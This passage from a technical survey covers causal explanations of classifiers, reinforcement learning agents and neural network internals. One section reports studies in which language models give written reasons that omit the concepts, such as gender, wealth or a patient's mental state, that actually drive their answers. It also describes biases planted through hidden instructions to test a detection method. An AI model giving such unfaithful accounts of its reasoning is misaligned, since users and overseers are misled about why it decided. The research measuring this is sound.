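In their first study on real images, Sani and colleagues trained a network to sort 3,538 photographs of birds into nine groups, such as sparrows. It reached 87% accuracy on test images. The photographs came with 312 yes-or-no attributes, which the researchers condensed to 26. They ran FCI on 50 resampled versions of the data and counted how often each attribute came out as a cause or possible cause of the prediction. Wing shape, wing pattern and tail shape came out this way most often. Wing colour did not appear to matter, and a heat map could not have separated its effect from that of wing pattern.

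The second study used 240 chest X-rays, half of them from patients with pneumonia, and seven findings taken from radiologists' reports. The network classified 75% of the 55 test images correctly. Over 100 resamples, FCI consistently identified collapsed lung tissue, infiltration (a hazy density in the lung) and fluid as causes or possible causes, but not masses or nodules.

Sani and colleagues find this reassuring because the three findings are clinically relevant to pneumonia. That relevance makes the explanation plausible, but it is weak evidence that the explanation is faithful. Nobody altered the fluid in an X-ray to see whether the output changed. The healthy comparison images also all had reports that listed no findings, so any finding in this sample indicated pneumonia. Part of the association between findings and predictions may come from that selection, which the graph does not represent.

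### Surrogates with a causal model inside

FCI yields one graph for the whole dataset. Moreira, Bono and colleagues (2024), in *DiConStruct*, wanted an explanation for each case, so they trained a surrogate, a second model that imitates the classifier and contains a structural causal model over concepts. The analyst has to supply the concept graph, either from expert knowledge or from a discovery algorithm. For each case, a network computes a background value uₖ for every concept k, and the surrogate then works through the graph from causes to effects:

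ĉₖ = σ(bₖ + σ⁻¹(uₖ) + Σ mⱼₖ).

Here ĉₖ is the probability that concept k is present, σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, bₖ is a constant, and each mⱼₖ is the contribution of direct cause j. The classifier's score is the last variable in the graph. To explain a case, the user sets a concept to present or absent and sees how the score changes.

Moreira and colleagues tested the surrogate on a network that detects warblers in bird photographs and on two fraud detectors. Its scores differed from the warbler network's by an average of 0.06 when it used the same weights for every photograph, and by 0.01 when the weights varied from case to case. But the surrogate computes the varying weights partly from the classifier's own score, which is the number it is supposed to reproduce. Both figures also come from unaltered photographs, and a surrogate can match the classifier on all of them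 and still be wrong about what the classifier would do if a concept changed.

Moreira and colleagues set two conditions for the explanations to be causally valid. The background values must be independent of one another, which means that no hidden common cause links the concepts. The list of concepts must also include every concept needed to account for the classifier's score, which they concede is a strong assumption. Training penalises the surrogate for dependent background values. This can make the surrogate meet the first condition, but the concepts may still share an unlisted cause in the world. *Debiasing Concept-based Explanations with Causal Analysis* (Bahadori and Heckerman, 2020) relaxes the second condition with a two-stage regression that removes confounding information from the concepts. In the paper's experiments, this method also works with an incomplete list.

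### Changing one concept and measuring the output

Experiments avoid much of this guesswork. Sani and colleagues mention a study in which researchers tested a commercial skin cancer detector on the same photographs with and without violet markings on the skin. They did not need a graph to find that the markings changed how likely the detector was to call a lesion cancerous.

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, turned such comparisons into a general measure. For a classifier f and a concept C that is present (1) or absent (0) in an image I,

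CaCE = E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)].

One test of the causal concept effect used images of a single bar, which a network had to classify as horizontal or vertical. In the training images, 90% of horizontal bars were red and 90% of vertical bars were green. The network nevertheless learned to ignore colour. Recolouring a bar left the network's prediction unchanged, so the causal concept effect of colour was zero. TCAV, a popular method that looks for a concept's direction in a network's activations, still gave colour an importance of 1.0.

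Removing the bicycles from a street scene is harder than recolouring bars. Goyal and colleagues used a generative model for realistic images and warned that it could reproduce the confounding, for instance by adding cars whenever it adds a bicycle. *OCCAM* (2026) instead removes one concept at a time from an existing image, which requires only the ability to query the classifier.

Text is easier to edit. Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) built the *CEBaB* benchmark from 2,299 restaurant reviews, which they paid people to rewrite so that one of four aspects changed and everything else stayed the same. "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" might become "Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter". This produced 15,089 texts in total. Five people checked each text, and 99% of the edits had changed the aspect as intended. Five people also gave each text a star rating,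 so researchers can measure an aspect's effect both on readers (world-level) and on a classifier (model-level). The table gives the average change in stars when an aspect goes from negative to positive, for readers and for BERT, a language model that Abraham and colleagues trained to predict the ratings.

| Aspect | Effect on readers' rating | Effect on BERT's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
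| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

Abraham and colleagues consider the two columns well aligned, and the order is the same in both. However, the model's response to service is about 45% larger than the readers'. An explanation of the model should report 1.42, even though 0.98 better describes how readers judge restaurants.

They then used the edited pairs to grade explanation methods, which had to predict, without seeing the edited text, how the model's output would change. A simple baseline did best overall, and most of the published methods could not match it. The baseline looks for another review with the desired combination of aspects and takes the difference between the model's outputs for the two reviews.

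### Testing the reasons that language models give

People can also ask a language model to explain its answers, and its explanations usually name concepts. Researchers can check these explanations by measuring how much each concept affects the answers. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 a hundred times whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was better qualified to be a nurse. It chose the woman 74% of the time and cited age, skills and personal traits. When the researchers swapped the genders and changed nothing else, it chose the older candidate, now a woman, 70% of the time, and its explanations still never mentioned gender.

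Matton and colleagues' general method uses a second language model to list the concepts in a question and to write versions of the question with one concept changed or removed. They measure a concept's effect by how much the edit changes the probability distribution over the tested model's answers, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The faithfulness score is the correlation, across concepts, between this effect and how often the tested model's explanations cite the concept.

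On 30 questions meant to elicit social bias, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56, with wide and overlapping uncertainty ranges. One question describes a rich man and a low-income man at a bake sale and asks which is generally incompetent. GPT-4o almost always answered that this was undetermined, but when the men's wealth was removed from the question, it often picked the man who had asked for help. Wealth therefore had a large effect on its answers (0.64), yet its explanations never mentioned it. They always cited what the men were doing, which had almost no effect (0.03). Matton and colleagues infer that safety training makes the model decline to choose when a question mentions social identity, and that the explanations don't reveal this. GPT-3.5 scored 0.72 on the same question even though its explanations almost never mentioned wealth, which did influence its answers,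 so a high correlation doesn't rule out a serious omission.

The scores were lower on 30 medical exam questions, between 0.30 and 0.50. In a question about a patient who had collapsed at cheerleading practice, her mental state on arrival affected Claude's answers more than any other concept. Claude never mentioned it in its explanations and always cited her vital signs, which had much less effect.

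In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated the search for unmentioned concepts and applied it to seven newer models that made hiring, loan and university admission decisions. A language model proposes concepts after reading a few applications, then writes one version of each application that strengthens a concept and one that weakens it. The procedure reports a concept if significantly more decisions flip in one direction than in the other and the tested model's written reasoning cites the concept in at most 30% of the flipped cases.

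Every gender effect that passed both tests favoured women, and every racial effect favoured the minority group, by between 1.5 and 6 percentage points. The search also found biases that earlier audits had not tested for, such as a preference for formal writing in loan applications. A third of the reported effects have 95% confidence intervals that include zero, so some individual findings are uncertain even though their direction is consistent. The researchers also tested the procedure on biases they had planted through hidden instructions. It found 85% of the biases that the model's reasoning did not mention, and wrongly reported none of those that the reasoning stated openly.

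### Edits that change more than one concept

All these experiments attribute a change in output to one concept, which is correct only if the edit changed nothing else, and automatic rewriting often changes other things too. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) studied reward models, which score chatbot answers during training, and found that GPT-4o nearly always corrects typing errors when asked to change only the sentiment of a text. Suppose that positive sentiment adds s to the score and correct spelling adds t. The positive rewrite of a negative review with typing errors then scores s + t higher than the original. *RATE* has GPT-4o rewrite the positive version back to negative and compares the two rewrites. Both have correct spelling, so their scores differ by s.

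The cancellation is exact on average under two assumptions. The unintended changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect on the score must not depend on the sentiment. A reward model that penalised typing errors only in positive reviews would violate the second assumption.

Arcuschin and colleagues instead had a language model judge whether the edits for each proposed concept were clean, which filtered out 42% of the concepts. Some odd edits still got through, including one that produced an applicant named Miguel Garcia with a Hindu affiliation. Matton and colleagues assume that each concept can change without affecting the others, and acknowledge that their method sometimes fails when concepts are correlated. For example, if a CV reveals an applicant's gender through both a first name and a women's sports team, removing only one may not change the model's decision,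 so both would appear irrelevant.

The effect of changing one concept sometimes includes changes to others. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) object that the human editors of CEBaB alter a text, whereas changing the concept in the world would also change whatever it causes. They wrote structural causal models for three settings, including CV screening, and had GPT-4o turn the concept values into text. In the CV model, gender affects a candidate's quality only through concepts such as education and work experience. When they change the gender, they recompute those concepts and generate a new CV with the same background details. Swapping only the pronouns would miss this pathway. The right version depends on the question, as with the Shapley values of Heskes and colleagues, and an auditor who suspects discrimination between equally qualified candidates needs the pronoun swap.

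The choice of reference changes which explanation methods look good. Earlier work had found that counterfactual texts written by a language model predicted the CEBaB effects better than matching with similar texts. On the new benchmark, the written counterfactuals ranked two concept changes correctly by effect 49% of the time, compared with 74% for the best matching method, even though the prompt allowed downstream concepts to change. The matched texts came from the same simulated process as the reference texts, which gives matching an advantage it might not have on real CVs.

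### Dependence on concepts and the steps of the computation

FCI uses only concept labels and predictions, so two networks that give the same prediction for every image get the same graph, even if they compute it differently. An arrow from wing shape to the prediction is correct if wing shape affects the prediction by some route through the pixels. It doesn't imply that the network has an internal variable for wing shape. A researcher would have to look inside the network to find one. Experiments that edit texts have the same limit. Arcuschin and colleagues note that female names may occur together with stereotyped occupations in the applications, and that separating these pathways would take more than queries to the model.

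A concept's effect also depends on how the concept gets into the input. Goyal and colleagues define the causal concept effect relative to a process that turns concepts into images. Pasting a bicycle into a photograph and photographing a street with a bicycle in it are different interventions, and a classifier may respond to them differently. For a given way of producing inputs, a concept graph can be faithful to how outputs depend on named concepts.

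Some researchers change the model so that the concepts become steps in its computation. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* describes networks that must predict through a graph of concepts arranged to match real-world mechanisms. Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, keep an existing network and attach a wrapper to its last internal layer. The wrapper converts that layer into one vector per concept and computes a new output from those vectors alone. Its training penalises any influence from absent concepts and rewards outputs that equal the sum of the present concepts' separate contributions. A user can then set one vector to zero and see exactly what that concept contributed.

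Rountree and colleagues say explicitly that these are effects within the wrapper, not effects of the inputs on the output. They also assume that the list of concepts captures the key factors behind the output. The original network still has a separate path from the same layer to its own output, and the contributions measured in the wrapper might not match what happens along that path.

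## Explaining a trained agent with a causal model of its environment

Unlike a classifier's output, an agent's actions change the situations it meets later. Someone who asks why a game-playing agent built a barracks usually wants to know what the barracks was for. In model-free reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which action to take in each state to earn reward, and this learned rule is called a policy. The agent doesn't learn a model of how the environment works, so nobody can look up which consequences it expected. Some researchers therefore build a causal model of the environment and use it to explain what the agent does.

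### Chains of effects that end in reward

Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, introduced the action influence model, a structural causal model in which every arrow carries the name of an action. Each variable has a separate equation for each action that affects it. Their main example is an agent for a simplified version of StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build bases and armies. The model has nine state variables and four actions. Supply depots and barracks affect the number of soldiers only when the agent trains marines, so one equation covers that case:

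soldiers = F_train(supply depots, barracks).

Further arrows lead from soldiers to destroyed enemy units and destroyed buildings, which bring reward. Madumal and colleagues drew the graph by hand, then used regression to fit the equations to records from the agent's training. Each record consists of a state, an action, a reward and the next state.

To answer "why A?", the method follows the arrows from action A to a reward. It reports the first variable on this chain, the variables immediately before the reward, and the reward itself. To answer "why not B?", it also traces the chain for B and reports only how the two chains differ. Suppose the agent builds a supply depot and a user asks why it didn't build barracks. The answer is that having more supply depots is more desirable, because the goal is to destroy more units and buildings. The method gets this answer by comparing the agent's one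 depot with three, the number the model treats as best for building barracks.

Madumal and colleagues tested the causal models by using them to predict agents' next actions in six environments. The method picks the action whose equation predicts the largest change in its variable, without using the agent's policy. This assumes that the agent tries to act optimally and will take whichever action has the biggest effect. The predictions were right 94.7% of the time in StarCraft II, but only 56.9% of the time for a walking robot, whose continuous actions the model can't represent accurately.

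They also recruited 120 people, in four groups of 30, to watch the StarCraft II agent and then predict its next action in eight new clips. A correct prediction earned two points and "I don't know" earned one, so someone who always answered "I don't know" would have scored 8 out of 16.

| Explanation | Mean score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Causal explanation | 10.90 |
| Causal explanation with more detailed actions | 10.20 |
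| Variables that the action is likely to increase | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

The causal explanations did significantly better than no explanation (p = 0.006) and than the list of variables (p = 0.034), but the more detailed version did not. On five-point scales, people rated the causal explanations about 0.7 to 1 point higher than the lists of variables for completeness, sufficient detail and satisfaction. Their ratings of how well they understood the agent and the four measures of trust did not differ significantly. Madumal and colleagues suggest that building trust may take more interaction, or that their agent may not be a trustworthy player.

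### Adding a model of the policy

The same researchers acknowledged in a follow-up, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), that their equations model the environment, not the agent's policy. The explanations therefore give reasons an action would be a good idea, which need not be the reasons the agent chose it. To address this, they trained a small decision tree as a surrogate to reproduce the agent's actions from the states. An explanation now starts from the variables the tree uses to reach the action and keeps only those that also lie on the action's causal chain.

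The researchers asked 30 people to explain agents' behaviour in their own words. Many of the 240 explanations mentioned a later action that the current one makes possible, so the researchers added a second component, a neural network that predicts this "distal" action. For example, the agent trains marines because it has fewer soldiers than the optimal 18, and because training them enables an attack.

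The tree predicted actions better than the equations did in all six environments:

| Environment | Equations, best of three fits | Small decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| StarCraft II | 94.7% | 97.4% |
| CartPole | 86.0% | 96.8% |
| Taxi | 74.2% | 82.4% |
| Lunar Lander | 72.1% | 72.8% |
| Mountain Car | 69.7% | 88.7% |
| Bipedal Walker | 56.9% | 68.0% |

In a study with 90 people, the new explanations clearly outperformed the earlier causal ones in only one of three scenarios, a building task that participants and the agent did together (81% correct against 50%, p < 0.001). The differences in a battle (p = 0.30) and a rescue mission (p = 0.10) could be due to chance. In the shared task, participants said what they would do next, not what the agent would do. The clearest gain is therefore stronger evidence that the explanations taught people how the task works than that they describe the agent.

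### Learning the graph from data

Drawing a causal graph by hand becomes impractical in large environments, so Yu, Ruan and Xing (2023), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model*, learn the graph from the agent's experience. They draw an arrow from a current variable to a variable at the next step if the two remain dependent given all the other current variables. A neural network estimates how much each arrow matters under each action. In a StarCraft II mini-game that rewards the agent for every new marine, the learned causal chains correctly included rules such as having to build a supply depot before a barracks.

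The graph had no arrow from workers to money, although more workers bring in more money. Yu and colleagues infer that the agent had not explored building workers enough for the data to show the effect. The Lunar Lander graph similarly contained no causes of the craft coming to rest, because the policy had provided too few opportunities to discover them. Here, though, they conclude that coming to rest is not an important consideration in the policy. But a gap that results from too little data doesn't show what the policy responds to.

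Yu and colleagues also used their causal model to train agents on simulated experience, and argue that this makes the explanations more faithful to the agent's intention. It does connect the explanations more closely to the policy, because the policy was optimised against the same model used to explain it. But the policy is still a function from states to actions, separate from the causal model, and training could have produced any rule that earned reward in the simulations.

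More recent work is divided on what such graphs explain. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey with experiments, still offers a causal model of the environment's dynamics as a way to understand why an agent takes specific actions. It checks whether the explanations agree with domain knowledge and whether they are stable across similar states, where they varied 82% less than random attributions. An explanation could pass both checks without describing the agent's policy.

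In *CausalXRL*, Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026) more cautiously describe their graphs as surrogates for the policy's behaviour on the recorded games, not as accounts of its internal reasoning. The graphs link quantities such as the numbers of barracks and enemy units, and predicted between 86% and 91% of actions in four environments. An ordinary decision tree did better in the simplest environment and worse in the other three. Eight experienced strategy players answered all eight prediction questions correctly with the graphs and four of eight without them. This is encouraging, but there is too little data for a statistical test.

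### Two policies with the same explanation

A hypothetical example shows what a model of the environment leaves out. Suppose an agent can attack or defend. Attacking works against a weak enemy but loses units against a strong one. In every game so far, strong enemies have appeared on a dark background and weak ones on a light one. Policy 1 defends when the enemy is strong, and policy 2 defends when the background is dark.

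| Enemy | Background | Seen so far? | Policy 1 | Policy 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Light | Yes | Attack | Attack |
| Strong | Dark | Yes | Defend | Defend |
| Strong | Light | No | Defend | Attack |
| Weak | Dark | No | Attack | Defend |

If an expert draws the graph, it will have an arrow from enemy strength to losses and none from the background. Both policies produced the same records, so the fitted equations are also the same. The method therefore gives the same explanation for both policies, that the agent defended because attacking a strong enemy would have meant losing units. Attacking would have had that effect in the game, but the explanation correctly describes what the agent responded to only for policy 1.

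Adding a decision tree doesn't help, because the tree learns from the same states and actions and has no basis for choosing between the two cues. Even if it happened to choose the background, the method would delete that variable from the explanation because it isn't on the causal chain. Learning the graph from these data would be worse, because the test that Yu and colleagues use would find no arrow to losses from either the background or enemy strength. Once one of them is known, the other adds no information about losses.

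An action influence model can't describe the agent's reasons because it has no equation for the action. It describes what follows when the action is set from outside, as in do(A = attack). The agent instead chooses its action through the function A = π(O), where O is what the agent observes and π is its policy. An explanation of the agent's reasons must show how A changes under do(O = o). To find this out, one would show the policy a strong enemy on a light background and record what it does. This requires changing only the policy's input, not the real enemy.

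### What the environment model can still explain

Defenders of these explanations can reply that they describe the consequences of actions correctly and help people predict the agent, as the 120-person study found. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which is about language models, judges an explanation's faithfulness by whether it helps an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. By that test, the explanation succeeds for both policies as long as strong enemies appear with dark backgrounds. It may also explain why training produced the behaviour, since both policies learned to defend in situations where defending helped.

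This defence is weakest when the agent makes mistakes. Knowing which action is best helps us predict an agent that usually takes it, but users often want an explanation because the agent did something strange. For policy 2, someone who relied on the environment model would predict the wrong action in both unseen situations.

Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, prove that no general method can recover an agent's intended outcomes after traditional reinforcement learning. An explanation such as "The goal is to destroy more units" may therefore not describe what the agent was trying to achieve. An estimate of total future reward, for instance, doesn't show which of several equally rewarding futures it represents. Their own method collects the necessary information during training. Whether a capable agent must contain a model of its environment is a separate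 theoretical question.

### Pong agents that watch the wrong paddle

Something close to the two-policies case occurs in the Atari game Pong. The computer opponent's paddle follows the ball, so the two are almost always at the same height. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) reports that agents learn to use the opponent's paddle to estimate where the ball is. Importance maps highlight the ball and both paddles, which suggests that the agent is tracking the ball. A correct causal model of Pong would suggest the same, because the agent has to hit the ball, and the opponent's paddle doesn't affect the ball's path while the ball is travelling towards the agent.

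Altering the game exposes the difference. In *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model*, Dillies, Blüml and colleagues (2025) show that an agent that reaches the maximum score in normal play moves the wrong way and misses the ball when they hide the opponent. Hiding the opponent's paddle also makes the picture unfamiliar, which could itself cause errors. The agent also performs worse when the opponent stands still while the ball travels towards the agent, and this result is more informative because the opponent remains visible.

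Blüml and colleagues applied such changes to 17 Atari games. Most of the changes made the games easier, but every type of agent they tested did worse overall. They also tested 128 people on 15 games and report that people adapted far better. A lower score shows that the agent relied on something the change disturbed, but we can't always tell from the score what that was.

The same correlation can introduce errors into the researcher's model of the environment. Dillies and colleagues fitted equations to the game's memory and found a rule in which the opponent moves at the ball's vertical speed. The opponent actually moves up or down depending on whether the ball is above or below it, but the simpler rule fits nearly all recorded play. They propose changing the ball's speed directly to expose such errors.

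### Interventions on actions and on observations

Some interventions on an agent do not reveal its reasons. In *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025) add small random changes to a policy's actions and measure the effect on total reward. They then reduce the whole episode to a simple model with a single high-level cause of that reward, chosen so that interventions on the model and on the full system have similar effects.

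The method showed that one policy for swinging up a pendulum performed better clockwise than anticlockwise, although the task is symmetrical, and that a table-tennis robot received less reward when it swung its arm forward too early. These are causal findings about why a policy succeeds or fails. But changing the actions would not distinguish the policy that responds to the enemy from the one that responds to the background, as long as the two cues keep occurring together.

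Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, intervene on the state that the policy receives. They trained three policies for Crafter, an open-world survival game. One seeks diamonds, one hoards items and one avoids attacking monsters. A language model drafts an explanation of a policy's action, splits it into claims, and tests doubtful claims by editing the state and running the policy again. For example, if the draft says the policy acted because iron was present, the system can remove the iron and check whether the action changes. In one example, two policies choose the same action in the same state under different decision rules, and the tested explanations distinguish them.

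To score an explanation, a language model uses it to make five predictions about what the policy will do in edited states, and the researchers run the policy to check them. Across 41 scenarios, 46% of predictions were correct when the system had tested its explanations by querying the policy, and 54% were correct for "why" questions. The best alternative reached 20%. A language model that knew about the game but had no tools for examining the policy reached 14%, although its explanations scored 0.99 out of 1 for fluency. When the system reflected on its draft without running tests, 18% were correct, so the improvement came from querying the policy.

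Kim and colleagues did not include an action influence model in the comparison, and they used one game and no human judges. The predictions also differ from one explanation to the next, so an explanation with simple claims may get easier tests. Still, this kind of test can distinguish the two policies in the constructed case, even if we don't suspect the background. If we replace the strong enemy with a weak one and keep the background dark, policy 1 attacks and policy 2 continues to defend, which counts against the claim that policy 2 was responding to the enemy. But a single edit can mislead, because a policy that defends when either sign of danger is present would also continue to defend, even though enemy strength affects its choices in other states.

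## Matching a causal model to a network's internal computation

Editing a policy's inputs can show what the policy responds to, but not the steps it takes from input to action. To test a claim about a network's steps, researchers write the claim as a small causal model, identify the parts of the network that should correspond to the model's variables, and overwrite those parts. The small model is a causal abstraction of the network if intervening on its variables has effects that match those of the corresponding interventions on the network.

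### One system at two levels of detail

The idea is older than its use on neural networks. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (Englberger and Dhami, 2025) adapts an example in which a campaign can show two advertisements to 100 voters. A detailed causal model has one variable for each person's vote. A simpler model could keep only the number of votes in favour, provided it still correctly predicts what happens when the campaign changes its advertisements.

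Rubenstein and colleagues made this requirement precise in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017). For models without randomness, such as most neural networks, the condition is

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

L is the detailed, low-level model and H is the simple, high-level one. Lᵢ is L after an intervention i. Run gives the values of all the variables once the model has finished computing. The alignment map τ translates a state of L into a state of H, and ω translates an intervention on L into an intervention on H. On the left side, we intervene on L, run it and translate the result. On the right side, we translate the intervention, apply it to H and run H. The results must agree for every intervention that ω can translate. Feeding in an input counts as an intervention on the input variables, so the condition also covers ordinary behaviour.

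Rubenstein and colleagues worked with probabilistic models, and their definition, as *Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (2024) restates it, requires both sides to have the same probability distribution. In *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018), Beckers and Halpern objected that a suitably chosen distribution can hide differences between two models, and they proposed a series of stricter definitions. They also let τ determine ω, so nobody can choose the two separately to force a match. In the voting example, fixing all 100 votes so that 60 are in favour corresponds to setting the total to 60, but fixing one person's vote doesn't correspond to any intervention on the simple model, because many totals remain possible.

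Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, adapted the theory to neural networks. They show that going from a network to a simple causal model always consists of three operations: ignoring some variables, merging groups of variables into one, and merging values that make no difference. They also extend the definition to variables spread across overlapping groups of neurons. Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, report that researchers have not agreed on when to use each of several related definitions. They propose a stricter definition, in which each function of the high-level model must correspond to its own part of the low-level model.

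### A three-gate circuit inside a small network

In their paper on computational explanation, Geiger and colleagues give an example small enough to check by hand. The task is to decide whether two pairs of symbols both match or both differ. Each symbol is 0 or 1. The high-level model is a circuit with inputs A₁ to A₄ and three gates. B₁ is 1 if A₁ = A₂, B₂ is 1 if A₃ = A₄, and the answer C is 1 if B₁ = B₂. Each gate is 0 otherwise.

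The low-level model is a network with inputs x₁ to x₄. Its first layer has four neurons:

H₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), H₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁), H₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄), H₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃).

The second layer has another four:

G₁ = max(0, H₁ + H₂ − H₃ − H₄), G₂ = max(0, H₃ + H₄ − H₁ − H₂), G₃ = H₁ + H₂, G₄ = H₃ + H₄.

The output is y = max(0, G₁ + G₂ − 0.99G₃ − 0.99G₄), and the network answers "yes" when y is 0.

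The alignment map specifies how to read the causal model's variables from the network, since no neuron is labelled "the first pair matches". It maps H₁ and H₂ together to B₁, setting B₁ to 1 when their values are equal, and maps H₃ and H₄ to B₂ in the same way. It sets C to 1 when y is 0, and ignores the second layer.

An interchange intervention runs the network on one input, the base, while replacing part of its internal state with the values that part has on another input, the source. For example, with (1, 1, 1, 0) as the base and (1, 0, 0, 0) as the source, the intervention could copy H₁ and H₂ from the source run into the base run. The matching intervention in the circuit sets B₁ to 0, its value for the source.

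| Run | H₁, H₂ | H₃, H₄ | G₁, G₂, G₃, G₄ | y | Network's answer | Circuit's B₁, B₂, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 | No | 1, 0, 0 |
| Source | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | No | 0, 1, 0 |
| Base with H₁, H₂ from source | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | Yes | 0, 0, 1 |

The network answers "no" to both inputs but "yes" after the swap, as the circuit predicts. The swap gives the network two pairs whose members differ, so the pairs are alike in that respect. The circuit's prediction also holds for every other choice of base and source. The second layer uses H₁ and H₂ only through their sum, which is 0 if the first pair matches and 1 if it doesn't.

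### Interchange intervention accuracy

The share of interchange interventions after which the network gives the output that the causal model predicts is the interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA. If D is the set of base and source pairs that we test, then

IIA = (number of pairs in D for which the two outputs agree) / (number of pairs in D).

The small network has 16 possible inputs, so there are 256 pairs of base and source inputs for each internal variable. The network and the causal model agree on all of them, so the IIA is 100%. If we used the same input as base and source every time, the swap would change nothing and IIA would reduce to ordinary accuracy. The information IIA adds beyond accuracy comes from pairs in which the two inputs give the variable different values.

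IIA measures the causal model and the alignment map together. Suppose we match B₁ with H₁ alone. H₁ is 1 when the first pair is (1, 0), but 0 when the pair is (0, 1) or its two values match. Copying H₁ therefore misses the difference in a source pair of (0, 1), and H₂ still signals a difference if the base pair is (0, 1). The swap then gives the predicted output for 176 of the 256 pairs, an IIA of 69%, although the circuit is a perfect abstraction of the network under the right alignment. Even 69% is less impressive than it sounds, because leaving the network unchanged would give the predicted output half the time.

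A language model has too many possible inputs to test every pair, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on a sample. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) develops statistical methods for evaluating causal claims from such interventions.

### Variables spread across neurons

In the small network, each variable has its own neurons by design. Networks that learn their weights rarely have this structure, because training rewards only the outputs and a later layer can use a weighted sum of many neurons as easily as a single neuron. The paper on computational explanation calls overlapping encodings, in which variables share neurons, a key lesson of neural network research in the 1980s.

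Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, demonstrate the problem with two neurons. Their network receives x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and decides whether both are 1. Its neurons are

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂ and h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂,

and it answers "yes" if h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1.8. The network is right for all four inputs. The causal model to test has one variable for each input and combines them with "and".

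We use (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, and copy the first variable from the source into the base. The causal model now has two 1s, so it predicts "yes". If we match its first variable with h₁, the same swap in the network replaces −0.34 with 0.60. The sum becomes 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54 and the network outputs "no", so the causal model appears to be wrong.

The weights 0.94 and 0.34 are the cosine and sine of 20 degrees, so the layer holds the two inputs in a coordinate system that is tilted by 20 degrees. Turning the axes back gives new coordinates

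y₁ = 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂ and y₂ = −0.34h₁ + 0.94h₂,

which equal x₁ and x₂. If we copy y₁ from the source and then turn the axes forward again, the neurons hold 0.60 and 1.28. They add up to 1.88, and the network answers "yes". Both variables were in the layer all along, but each one was a direction across both neurons.

### Distributed alignment search

With two neurons, we can work out the right rotation from the weights. In a trained network nobody knows it in advance, so Geiger, Wu and colleagues learn it with a method called distributed alignment search (DAS). The researcher chooses a layer, a variable of the causal model and a number of dimensions k. DAS then repeats the following steps for many pairs of inputs:

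1. Run the network on the base and the source, and record the layer's activations, h_b and h_s.
2. Rotate both sets of activations, replace k coordinates of the base with those of the source, and rotate back.
3. Let the network finish the base run from the altered activations.
4. Compare its output with the causal model's output after the matching swap, and adjust the rotation to reduce the difference.

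If the k rows of the matrix R are the directions to swap, the altered activations are

h_new = h_b + Rᵀ(Rh_s − Rh_b).

DAS keeps the network's weights fixed and changes only the alignment map, searching for directions that behave like the variable in the causal model.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues first tried DAS on the task of the three-gate circuit, which psychologists call hierarchical equality. They trained a three-layer network on sets of four objects, each represented by a random vector, until it solved the task perfectly on vectors that were not in its training data. They then tested three causal models that all solve the task. One computes both equality relations before combining them, one computes only the first pair's relation before the final step, and one stores only the first object's identity and computes everything else in the final step. For comparison, they also matched each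 variable with its own neurons, either by searching over groups of neurons or by taking the neurons closest to the directions DAS found. The table gives the IIA in the first layer, where 0.50 is chance.

| Variables of the causal model | Best result with DAS | Search over groups of neurons | Neurons closest to the DAS directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both equality relations | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
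| First equality relation only | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Identity of the first object | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

With separate neurons, the circuit scored 0.73 at most, which could have led a researcher to reject it, but after a rotation it fit perfectly. The scores are somewhat inflated because they come from the best of three runs and from the pairs that DAS trained on, but that can't explain why the third causal model, scored the same way, stayed near chance.

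A causal model can reach a perfect IIA even when the network has not yet computed one of the model's variables. In their second experiment, Geiger, Wu and colleagues used a version of BERT that judges whether one sentence implies another. The sentences differ in one word, as when "taxi" becomes "car", and about half of them contain a negation that reverses the answer. A causal model with one variable for negation and another for whether the first word implies the second reached an IIA of 1.00 in layer 9. But when the researchers searched within the subspace for the second variable, they found that it split almost perfectly into the identities of the two words (IIA up to 0.98). BERT had not yet computed the relation between them. The outputs matched anyway because copying both words also copies their relation. The same search found no such split in the equality network (IIA of about 0.51),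 which suggests that this network had computed whether the objects matched and no longer represented which objects they were.

### Causal steps learned from labelled examples

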